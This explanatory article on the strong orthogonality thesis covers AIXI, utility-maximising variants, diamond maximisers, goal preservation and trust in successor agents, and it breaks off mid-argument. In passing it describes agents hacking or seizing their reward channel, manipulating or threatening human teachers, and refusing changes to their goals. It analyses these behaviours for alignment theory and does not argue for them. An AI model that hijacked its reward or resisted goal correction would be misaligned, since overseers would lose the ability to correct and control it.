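# The Strong Orthogonality Thesis and the Intelligence-Engine Model of Agents

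## What does the strong orthogonality thesis claim?

The orthogonality thesis, in its usual form, is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could want almost anything, including things that people find pointless. The strong orthogonality thesis is the further claim that an intelligent agent pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, stated the general thesis in 2012, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later divided it into a weak and a strong form. Much of the later argument has taken place on internet forums, and a fair amount of it comes from people using one name for different claims.

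### Agents, goals and intelligence

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based partly on their expected consequences. A person is an agent, and so would be an AI system that ran a factory. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A complete policy for a chess player would specify a move for every possible position.

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. Since agents rarely know for certain what will happen, they weigh each score by how probable the outcome is. If U(o) is the score of an outcome o, and P(o | π) is the probability of that outcome under a policy π, then the expected score of the policy is

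EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Take an agent whose score is simply the number of paperclips in existence. It can run a small workshop, which will certainly make 1,000 paperclips, or build a factory, which has a 30% chance of making 5,000 and a 70% chance of making none. The workshop scores 1,000 and the factory 1,500, so the agent builds the factory. Another agent might score an outcome 1 if at least 500 paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. For that agent the workshop scores 1 and the factory 0.3, so it runs the workshop. The two agents agree about every fact and every probability. They differ only in U.

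A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it serves a final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a chess player who wants to capture the opponent's queen only because this makes checkmate more likely. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what a human mind can.) The orthogonality thesis is about final goals. Everyone agrees that intelligence affects instrumental goals, since a better player picks better captures.

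The thesis also depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than rationality as some philosophers understand it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner, and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. He might, for instance, book all his dental work for Tuesdays.

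### Bostrom's thesis and Yudkowsky's two forms

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are orthogonal (at right angles), and nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. His claim is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

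Bostrom qualifies both halves of the claim with "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated set of goals. A system may also need to connect a goal to its decision-making processes before the goal counts as its own, and that takes processing power. These limits rule out the corner of the graph where low intelligence meets complicated goals. Bostrom's other exception is an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself. Such a mind can exist, but it might not stay intelligent for long.

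In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. Engineers who knew how to build a superintelligent agent might still find it hard to give it a chosen goal. He also thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. So the thesis, as he first presented it, allowed that agents with some goals are harder to build than others.

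The phrase "in principle" leaves open how natural each pairing of intelligence and goal is. Jessica Taylor (2024) notes in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that an agent might exist, in the mathematician's sense, for every pairing, while some pairings are much more natural than others. Taylor prefers to argue with Yudkowsky's version because he separates existence from naturalness.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, presents a weak and a strong form of the thesis. Both concern tractable goals, meaning goals for which feasible computation can find good policies. The weak form is that, for any such goal, at least one possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings: "the agent is as tractable as the goal". Suppose a function U scores outcomes. An agent that pursues U has to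 work out which policies would lead to high scores, which is very hard or even impossible for some choices of U. According to the strong thesis, the agent's thinking need not involve any other difficulty.

Yudkowsky counts only the difficulty of finding outward actions that serve outward ends as a goal's own difficulty. Any special difficulty in keeping a goal counts against the thesis. Suppose that, for every goal except kindness, an agent found it very hard to work out how to go on having the goal, or how to build a successor that shared it. Without Yudkowsky's restriction, a defender could treat this as part of the goal's own difficulty, which would make the thesis true by definition.

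Until November 2023, Yudkowsky's summary of the strong form concerned the difficulty of "creating" an agent with a given goal. He then changed this to difficulty in "the existence of" such an agent. The newer wording makes a smaller claim, because a mind might be able to have a certain goal without difficulty even if engineers had no idea how to give it that goal.

### The aliens who pay for paperclips

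Yudkowsky explains the strong form with a story in which aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special trouble pursuing this goal. They would estimate how many paperclips different policies would yield and look for policies that yield a lot. They would also remember to grow food, because starving people make few paperclips, and they would see when building better machines first would lead to more paperclips.

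An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, with no aliens paying it, faces the same questions as the paid planners about how many paperclips each policy would yield, and the answers are the same. The planners' desire for money gives them a reason to ask these questions but doesn't enter into the calculation. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that, to whatever extent you (or a superintelligent version of you) could work out how to earn the payment, the agent that wants paperclips could do at least as well. If anything, it has slightly less to work out, because it doesn't have to consider whether the aliens will pay.

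The story also shows how the strong thesis could be false. Maybe a mind could keep wanting paperclips only if it were unable to notice how pointless they are, and maybe that inability would make it worse at thinking in general. A superintelligence working for pay would not have this handicap, so it would plan better than one that really wanted paperclips, and the strong thesis would be false. The weak thesis might still be true if a bigger computer could make up for the handicap.

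Taylor basically accepts the story but notes that it asks the reader to keep human goals and add a strange belief, that paperclips bring rewards, rather than imagine having a strange goal. Taylor would prefer to put the reward in the far future, perhaps even in another universe, so that the belief behaves more like a final goal. But such beliefs change as a mind improves. A smarter planner would revise its opinion of which aliens keep their promises, and would eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip. This seems right, though limited in scope. The story makes it plausible that planning for paperclips takes no special sort of mind, but it leaves open whether the goal would stay the same as the mind got smarter.

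### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis is true if the space of possible designs contains at least one suitable design for each goal. It need not hold for every kind of agent. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal arriving through its senses. Nobody could easily rework AIXI-tl to care about the number of diamonds in the world, but other designs may do better.

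The thesis is about which AIs are possible, not which ones developers will want to build. The possible AIs include kind ones as well as paperclip maximisers, at least if "kind" means something that a person could work out how to be if paid enough. Yudkowsky cares about the thesis because it supports two practical propositions, that people could build a kind AI and that they could also try and fail, in which case the AI would not become kind by itself. He is arguing against people who think that some goal is inevitable. They might hold, for instance, that any AI told to make paperclips would reflect, find the goal stupid and come to value all sapient life.

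Someone can claim that a paperclip maximiser could be built without recommending paperclips or treating all moralities as equally valid. Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Yudkowsky does see a conflict with the view that knowing what is right must motivate any mind that has this knowledge. Someone who holds that view can reply that the paperclip maximiser doesn't *truly* understand what is right, or isn't *truly* intelligent. Yudkowsky answers that a machine able to build a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star) is just as powerful whether or not we describe it in those terms.

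In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) distinguishes two claims. "Logical orthogonality" holds that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among the possible minds. "Empirical orthogonality" holds that realistic training and competition could plausibly produce a superintelligence with a goal like that. Lumpenspace grants the logical claim entirely but disputes the empirical one. Yudkowsky's strong thesis lies somewhere between them. It is stronger than the logical claim because it also rules out hidden handicaps, but it includes no estimate of how often any given goal will arise.

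### Readings that people confuse

A commenter on Arbital complained that people defend a version of the thesis that is true but useless, then rely on one that is useful but implausible, and may not notice the switch. The complaint is fair for many arguments on the subject, and people can avoid the problem by stating which version they mean.

Taylor reads "no extra complication" as a claim about the length of computer code:

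code for the agent ≈ code for its intelligence + code for its goal + a constant

The constant is the fixed amount of code that joins the two parts. Suppose a certain level of intelligence takes a million lines and the paperclip goal takes a hundred. The agent should need about 1,000,100 lines, plus the constant. If it needed another 200,000 lines to keep it from reasoning its way out of the goal, the thesis would be false on this reading. Taylor also counts a saving against the thesis. If a goal reused concepts already present in the agent's intelligence, the total would be shorter than the sum, and some pairings of intelligence and goal would be more natural than others. A saving is less clearly a problem for Yudkowsky's version, which excludes only added difficulty.

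Short code can still run slowly, so efficiency is a separate question. In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano found that they were using different standards. Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. A permanent 5% gap would therefore be compatible with the thesis under Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's. How much such a gap would matter is also disputed.

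Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that in *any* environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that more or less any such pair is compatible in *some* environment. They argue that an agent surrounded by powerful rivals might do best to rewrite its own goal, and they say that this counts only against their strong thesis. A reader who knows only Yudkowsky's terms could easily think from their title that the paper refutes his claim.

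Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) distinguishes the freedom to choose a goal when designing an agent from the freedom to swap goals while the agent is running, and focuses on swapping. Millidge describes an agent whose world model (which predicts the results of its actions), planner, and reward function can each be replaced "without issue". A reader objected that choice at design time had always been the core of the thesis, and Millidge agreed to look for another name, suggesting "well factoredness". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the same essay described the difference as one of logical order. The familiar thesis is that for any goal there is a possible agent that pursues it, whereas swapping requires a single agent that will take any goal.

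The remaining reading is that all goals are about equally likely in practice. The name can be read this way because statisticians call uncorrelated variables "orthogonal". But another commenter in that discussion pointed out that the possibility of an agent with a given goal doesn't show that all goals are equally likely to occur. Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build suggests that some goals are more likely than others.

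| Reading | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A design exists (Yudkowsky's weak form) | For any tractable goal, some possible agent of arbitrarily high intelligence pursues it. | A proof that no agent above a certain level of intelligence can pursue some tractable goal. |
| No added code length (Taylor) | An agent's code is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. | A goal for which even the shortest agent is much longer than that or, as Taylor sees it, much shorter. |
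| No loss of efficiency (Yudkowsky and Christiano) | An agent with any tractable goal can be about as efficient as any rival with the same resources. | A tractable goal whose best possible agents stay behind such rivals by more than the agreed margin. |
| Compatibility in every environment (Miller and colleagues' "strong" form) | Whatever the environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. | An environment in which agents of a certain intelligence reliably abandon a wide range of goals. |
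| Free choice at design time (Millidge) | Designers can construct an agent to pursue any tractable goal. | A tractable goal that no method of construction can give to an agent. |
| Free swapping at run time (Millidge) | A single running agent can exchange its goal for any other and pursue the new one equally well. | An agent that performs badly after a swap, which refutes the claim for agents of that design. |
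| Equal likelihood in practice | The systems that people actually produce are about as likely to have one goal as another. | A clear tendency for training or competition to produce some goals more often than others. |

These claims need different kinds of evidence. A survey of existing AI systems could not refute the weak thesis, because a design missing from the survey might still be possible. One example would show that an agent with a particular goal is possible, but showing this for all tractable goals would require a general argument. Claims about efficiency are nearly as hard to test, because the strong thesis concerns the best possible agent for each goal, and engineers can compare only the agents they have.

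Claims about training are easier to test. Lumpenspace lists several findings that would support empirical orthogonality, including that increasingly capable models keep to their literal training targets even as the concepts they use to describe the world change, and that self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherit. Researchers could look for both. If they instead found that goals drifted in every system they tried, that would be evidence against the expectation that a training run will produce a paperclip maximiser, but it would not affect the weak thesis.

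## What is an intelligence engine, and has one been specified?

An intelligence engine is a world model and a planner that together pursue whatever utility function they are given. Writers use various names for the idea. In *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the orthogonality thesis, Stuart Armstrong describes a utility function that sits "separately from the intelligence module", so changing the agent's goal only requires replacing that function.

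An agent with this design decides what to do in three steps. For each policy it could follow, the world model predicts the possible outcomes and how probable they are. The utility function scores each outcome, which gives the policy an expected score. The planner then outputs the policy with the highest expected score:

π* = argmax E[U | π]

Here E[U | π] is the expected score written earlier as EU(π), and "argmax" means the policy for which this number is largest. U appears only in the scoring step.

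Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses this to argue for the orthogonality thesis by construction. Suppose a system can answer how many paperclips each action would lead to, which is the question the planners paid by aliens faced. According to Yudkowsky, "hooking up that answer to motor output" produces an agent that seeks paperclips, and better answers make the agent more powerful.

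The argument starts from a system that can already judge plans and find good ones. Arbital lists the search for a good policy as a separate question because a system might be good at judging any plan it is shown and still be bad at finding plans worth judging. The goal also has to be definite enough to compute. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, so a clip that lasts ten years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts a year.

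### Clips and staples

Suppose a workshop's manager is an agent of this kind. Plan A yields 90 clips and 10 staples, and plan B yields 20 clips and 80 staples. Plan C starts with research, which has a 0.8 chance of success. If the research succeeds, the agent can make either 150 clips or 140 staples. If it fails, the workshop makes nothing. Since a policy includes what the agent does later, plan C is two policies, one that makes clips after a success and one that makes staples.

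| Policy | Expected clips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90 | 10 |
| Plan B | 20 | 80 |
| Plan C, then clips | 0.8 × 150 = 120 | 0 |
| Plan C, then staples | 0 | 0.8 × 140 = 112 |

Without plan C, an agent that wants clips chooses A. If you replace "clips" with "staples" in its utility function and change nothing else, it chooses B. With plan C available, both agents choose research, one expecting 120 clips and the other 112 staples. They behave the same way until the research succeeds, and then they make different things.

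Research is an instrumental goal for both agents, but this depends on the numbers. If the chance of success were 0.58, research would yield 87 expected clips and about 81 expected staples. The first agent would go back to plan A, while the second would still do research.

The swap was easy because the table already had a column for staples. If the world model had predicted only clips, or had made predictions from which nobody could count staples, the new utility function would have had nothing to score. Keeping columns for goals the agent may never have also takes resources. It also helped that the table was short. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step has 2^1023 policies for its first ten steps, so a real planner can't list them all.

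### AIXI

The best-known exact specification of an engine is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward. Its task is to collect as much total reward as it can over its lifetime. An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could, in principle, compute the expected total reward for every policy and choose the best, which Hutter considers unremarkable. The problem is hard because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

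AIXI's answer is to consider every environment that a computer program could simulate. Call one of these environments ν. AIXI gives it the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff had invented this kind of weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences, and Hutter extended it to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. If V(π, ν) is the expected total reward from following policy π in environment ν, then AIXI's policy is

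argmax Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all the environments. This is the engine's formula with a particular world model, and with total reward as the utility function.

Suppose two environments fit everything AIXI has seen so far, and their shortest programs are 10 and 13 bits long. The first has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. AIXI can press one of two buttons. In the first environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. In the second, the left gives 0 and the right gives 10. The expected reward is 8/9 for the left button and 10/9 for the right, so AIXI presses the right one. If no reward arrives, it discards the second environment and presses the left button from then on.

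No computer could run AIXI, and no program can be a universal world model. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run it and always output the opposite bit. This produces a computable sequence that the first program gets wrong every time. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) generalises it to show that Solomonoff's approach fails to meet two plausible requirements of computability for a universal predictor.

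Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. It searches for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will obtain, and in each cycle it takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXI-tl is, in a precise sense, more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. But its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, about as long as a twelve-letter word, 2^l is about 10^30. Hutter thinks a direct implementation could work in toy environments at best.

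Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI is not clearly the best possible agent. Hutter gives an example in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to "heaven", where every reward is 1, or to "hell", where every reward is 0. If nothing indicates which action leads where, each choice sends the agent to hell in one of the two possible worlds.

A later result is more damaging. AIXI's weights depend on the programming language, because the length of a program does. People often treat the choice of language as unimportant for prediction in the long run, but Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI can keep its initial bias for ever, because it doesn't explore enough. An agent that wrongly expects hell as soon as it tries anything new will never do so, and so will never find out that it was wrong. Extra exploration can reduce the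 problem, as Meulemans and colleagues note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). This fault is in the world model and would hinder any goal that required exploration, so it isn't obviously a reason to expect some goals to be harder to have than others.

### Why diamonds are harder to load than rewards

Hutter made reward part of AIXI's input because he expected its environment to be people, who would want to tell it what is good and what is bad. A trainer could reward AIXI for making paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday. Since a reward signal can encode almost any task, this gives the trainer, to some extent, the free choice of goal described in the intelligence-engine model. But AIXI's utility function is the same on both days, because it is always the total reward AIXI receives.

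An agent that wants reward may find better ways to get it than doing what its trainer intended. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post by the LessWrong user Anja, compares AIXI to an agent that watches bars on a screen and wants them to be as high as possible, but doesn't connect them with anything in the world. Hutter noted in 2003 that a clever agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers, or hack its reward feedback directly. He thought AIXI would probably resist hacking, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking would be unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

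That reassurance seems weak, since an agent could seize the reward channel and then guard it. Hutter was later more pessimistic, writing with Cohen and Vellambi in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually hijacks its reward.

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a goal about the world instead. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as is physically possible. The goal is deliberately simple. A carbon atom counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the score is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state. The designer may assume a finite computer of any size. When the article appeared, nobody had a solution even on these terms.

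Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why AIXI-tl doesn't provide one. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and output predicted observations and rewards, and they can compute these predictions in any way. If the agent has a webcam, people know what a program's output means, because it has the same format as the webcam's signal. The program may also contain a model of every atom in the world, but nobody knows the model's format, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. The program might even predict the webcam's signal by simulating another universe in which an intelligent civilisation is predicting it. To count diamonds, the utility function would then have to find that civilisation, decode its thoughts and look for the concept of a diamond. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds is easy, but then it can take over the webcam and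 show itself pictures.

A designer could instead allow only hypotheses that people know how to read. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of simple, indivisible atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. A short piece of code could count the diamonds in any such universe. But real atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, so the real world isn't one of these universes. AIXI-atomic's best explanation of its observations would be an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe *outside* that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do.

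Other formats might work better. For example, if a model represents causes explicitly, a designer might be able to point to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This could still fail if the most natural model is a simulation of some other program.

A commenter under the article doubts that the problem is so deep, and attributes it to writing a model of the world by hand and specifying what counts as diamond in it. The commenter argues that an AI that had learned what a word refers to could use the same ability to work out what it refers to under a new physical theory, but still thinks there is a real problem in getting agents to care about the world. The objection is plausible, but it means that designers could not write the whole goal in advance and plug it in, because the agent would have to learn part of it with the same abilities it uses to understand everything else.

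### Versions with other utility functions

Several people have rewritten AIXI's formula to accept a utility function instead of total reward. Anja's version scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Alex Mennen objected, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), that this function still has access only to what the agent sees. The function could give low scores to histories in which the agent appears to tamper with its own inputs, but the agent would exploit any gap in the rule.

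Mennen proposed scoring the program that the world runs on, together with the agent's actions, because these determine everything that happens. At the start of its life, the agent chooses

argmax Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × U(q, the actions that π takes in q)

where q ranges over all programs and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Later it leaves out the programs that its observations have ruled out. Since U now applies to the world itself, it could in principle reward diamonds and ignore pictures of them.

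If an agent lives for ever, U needs some restriction, because otherwise there may be no best policy. In Mennen's example, the agent can do *a* or *b* at each step. Doing *b* for the first time at step n scores 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Never doing *b* scores 0. Waiting one more step before doing *b* always scores higher, so the agent waits for ever and scores 0.

To exclude such cases, Mennen requires U to be bounded and continuous. Continuous means that if two courses of action agree for long enough, their scores must be close. The example breaks this rule because waiting forever scores 0 and waiting a million steps scores almost 1, even though the two agree for those million steps. Mennen proves that if U meets both conditions, a best policy exists and the agent's formula achieves the maximum.

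This is an intelligence engine, with U left to be specified. But U has to accept any program, identify everything that happens in it, and rate how desirable that is. Nobody knows how to write such a function for diamonds.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, developed the mathematics for a broad class of utility functions. Like Anja's, these functions apply to histories, and the environments no longer need to supply rewards. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function of this kind. The class includes some goals unrelated to reward in the usual sense, such as a "knowledge-seeking" agent's goal of being surprised.

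Wyeth and Hutter also had to deal with a problem that is easy to miss when the agent only adds up rewards. Some of the programs in AIXI's world model eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can filter them all out. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies and its history ends. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, meaning that the history continues but the program doesn't predict how. They then consider an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

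Whether a stop in the predictions means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before the payment. The first reward counts at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1 in total. If a stop means death, the agent earns nothing afterwards, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. If a stop means ignorance, even the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, because that is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so action 2 is better, although the world model is the same. Someone who loads a goal into this engine therefore has to specify how much an unfinished history is worth.

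Wyeth and Hutter's other main result is that, with the pessimistic treatment of ignorance, a program can compute better and better lower estimates that approach a policy's true value, provided that U can be approximated from below in the same way. If a stop is treated as death, this can fail, for instance when some rewards are negative. They point out that the result doesn't directly improve on the known ways of approximating AIXI. It also doesn't solve the diamond problem, because a function of histories depends only on what the agent does and observes, not directly on the diamonds in the outside world.

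### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong writes that AIXI and its computable relatives work with any utility function, so the orthogonality thesis "seems trivially true" for idealised agents. The theorems support the slightly narrower claim that for any suitably continuous utility function in the right format, there is a well-defined agent that maximises its expected value, and the rest of the agent's formula is the same for every such function. This is enough to refute the view that every possible mind, however idealised, must end up with the same goal.

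The words "in the right format" help resolve an apparent conflict on Arbital. Its article on orthogonality says there are formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and optimise "any given goal". Its article on diamonds says nobody can write such a formula for diamonds, even with unlimited computing. Both can be right if a "given" goal is already in a form the agent can score. If the environment is a simulation whose code lists every carbon atom and its bonds, a designer can easily write a function that counts the diamonds, and a big enough computer can try every policy. In an unknown world, the designer has to write the function without knowing what the agent's model of the world will look like.

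The existence proof has a gap for goals about an unknown world. A suitable function could exist even if nobody knew how to write it, so the gap may reflect limits on human knowledge rather than on which agents are possible. In that case, engineers would have trouble building such an agent, but the gap wouldn't count against the thesis.

Efficiency is a bigger problem. Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to practical ones with a thought experiment in which an agent like AIXI, with vast resources and some goal G, sets out to design an AI that could run in our world and would pursue G. If it succeeds, a practical agent with goal G is possible, whether or not anyone ever builds it. Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that even this designer would fail for some G, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. According to Arbital, there is similarly no apparent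 reason why agents that maximise worthwhile happiness should have practical versions while paperclip maximisers do not.

This is a reasonable challenge to sceptics, but it isn't a proof. The designer can find an efficient agent with goal G only if one exists, which is the point in dispute. AIXI can't settle it, because brute force obscures the differences that the strong thesis is about. AIXI-tl's computing time is of the same order whether its trainer rewards something easy or something very hard, so the formula wouldn't show whether practical agents need more computing for some goals than for others.

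AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols but have no access to each other's workings. Real agents are part of their environments and can break. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. It has no time to learn from the mistake, so it needs a built-in ability to look after itself.

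More learning wouldn't fully solve this for AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses can include AIXI. It therefore can't represent itself as part of the world or consider other agents like itself. Treating the missing probability as a chance of death doesn't obviously help either, since Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this probability tends to coincide with the chance of death. Meulemans and colleagues have extended the theory to agents that are part of their environments and can reason about other universal agents. *From AGI to ASI* credits this work with addressing AIXI's inability to represent both itself and other agents like it.

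An agent that is part of the world may also be able to change its own code, including its utility function. Arbital notes that the simplest formulas for an ideal agent with any chosen goal give the agent no option to modify itself. The formulas therefore leave open whether an agent that could change its goal would keep it.

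## Why would a goal add no difficulty of its own?

Defenders of the strong thesis argue that efficient agents could have any tractable goal, and that an agent able to change its goal would keep it. In outline:

1. Which policy would produce the most paperclips is a question of fact. An agent can answer it without any opinion on whether paperclips are worth making.
2. An agent that answers it well will notice when science, money or allies would lead to more paperclips. It doesn't have to value these things for their own sake.
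3. The same agent will notice that it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them, so it will keep its goal.
4. None of this depends on anything peculiar to paperclips.

If all four claims are true, an agent with a tractable goal needs only the ability to work out how to achieve it. A more general argument, based on the number of possible minds, supports the weak thesis at most.

### The number of possible minds

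All human brains have the same main parts, so people are probably much more alike than possible minds in general. Arbital's example is a space of minds that each take a million bits to describe. There are 2^1,000,000 of these, a number with about 301,000 digits. Each one is a chance for the claim that *some* mind has a certain property to be true, and for the claim that *no* mind has it to be false.

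This argument helps against the assumption that an AI would be a slightly odd sort of person. But the same argument could be made for any property, including impossible ones. No mind knows the largest prime number, for example, because there isn't one. The argument also doesn't address how well a mind that wants paperclips would think. Arbital concedes that a sceptic could accept the argument and still expect such minds to be feeble, needlessly complicated or unlikely to arise.

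In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argues for the weak thesis more specifically by listing what someone must believe to deny that an efficient agent could have some goal G. They must believe that no human society could build such an agent, even with a million years and huge resources, that no alien society could either, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. They must also believe that a society that badly wanted G could not achieve it, because a society that did would itself be an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

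He excludes a few goals, such as one that takes twenty years to check each time. With those exceptions, the list makes the weak thesis very plausible, but its claims all follow from the first denial, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Questions of fact

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality pass from statements about what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. You can see that it is sunny by looking out of the window. To conclude that you ought to go outside, you also need a premise like "it is better to be warm than cold".

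Arbital's argument needs only the premise that you can find out whether it is sunny without first deciding what you ought to do. This is easier to establish than whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers still dispute. In the same way, an agent can find out how many paperclips a policy would yield without deciding whether paperclips matter. If so, an agent that ranks actions by how many paperclips they yield can know as much about the world as one that ranks them by moral worth.

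Arbital gives two ways to picture such an agent. In the first, the agent ranks options by whether they lead to more paperclips, as humans rank them by which is better. A reader might then ask why a brilliant agent wouldn't notice that the human ranking is better justified. In the second picture, which Arbital considers deeper, the agent considers only questions of fact. It works out which action leads to the most paperclips and takes it. It never considers what is valuable or justified, so if it dismantles someone for their atoms, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life.

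This supports the strong thesis, since it implies that the agent's goal need not impair its knowledge of the world. But the argument has a gap. No real agent can investigate everything, so it has to choose which questions to pursue, and that requires a ranking too. Perhaps an agent that cares only about paperclips would choose its questions badly.

### Why a paperclip maximiser would study physics

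Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser need not lose out to more curious agents through a lack of interest in electromagnetism. Anyone who says it would is claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips than the agent does. If the agent plans at least as well as its critic, it knows about that policy too.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 hours and can bend 10 paperclips an hour by hand, which would give it 10,000. If it spends 400 hours studying electricity, it can build a machine that makes 100 an hour and end up with 60,000, so it will study electricity. An agent that loved physics for its own sake might study for 700 hours and have time to make only 30,000.

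This argument supports the strong thesis more directly because it concerns efficiency. Research often proves useful in ways nobody foresaw, so an agent that studied only what looked useful would miss things. An agent that knows this can set aside time for exploring. It could even have a built-in habit of exploring without having knowledge as a final goal. This assumes that the agent can judge the value of exploration without too much computation. For an agent with limited computing power, a simple liking for novelty might do nearly as well while using less of it.

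### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he can predict that after taking the pill he would kill some of them, so he refuses. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to turn itself into an agent that promotes the welfare of all sapient life. It judges the change by its present goal, and the change would lead to fewer paperclips. (It might accept if a powerful rival rewarded it for changing.)

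If an agent protects its goal with the same planning it uses for everything else, keeping the goal adds no special difficulty, which supports the strong thesis.

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an agent that rewrites its code to become smarter may not know exactly what the new version will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as essentially the same problem as building a successor that shares the agent's goals. The agent has to decide whether to trust something more intelligent than itself.

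### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that reason by logical proof. They called these agents tiling agents because the same design should repeat from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the set-up. Each agent has a goal, written as a logical statement, and takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve the goal. Building another agent is one of the possible actions.

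Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the agents write their proofs. An agent is considering whether to build a smarter successor with the same goal and the same T. It runs into trouble as follows:

1. The agent can't predict everything its successor will do. If it could, it would gain little from building one.
2. It does know how the successor decides. If the successor burns down the workshop, it must have found a proof in T that burning down the workshop achieves the goal.
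3. To approve the successor, the agent needs to know that such a proof would be right. So it has to prove, within T, "if T proves that burning down the workshop achieves the goal, then it does".
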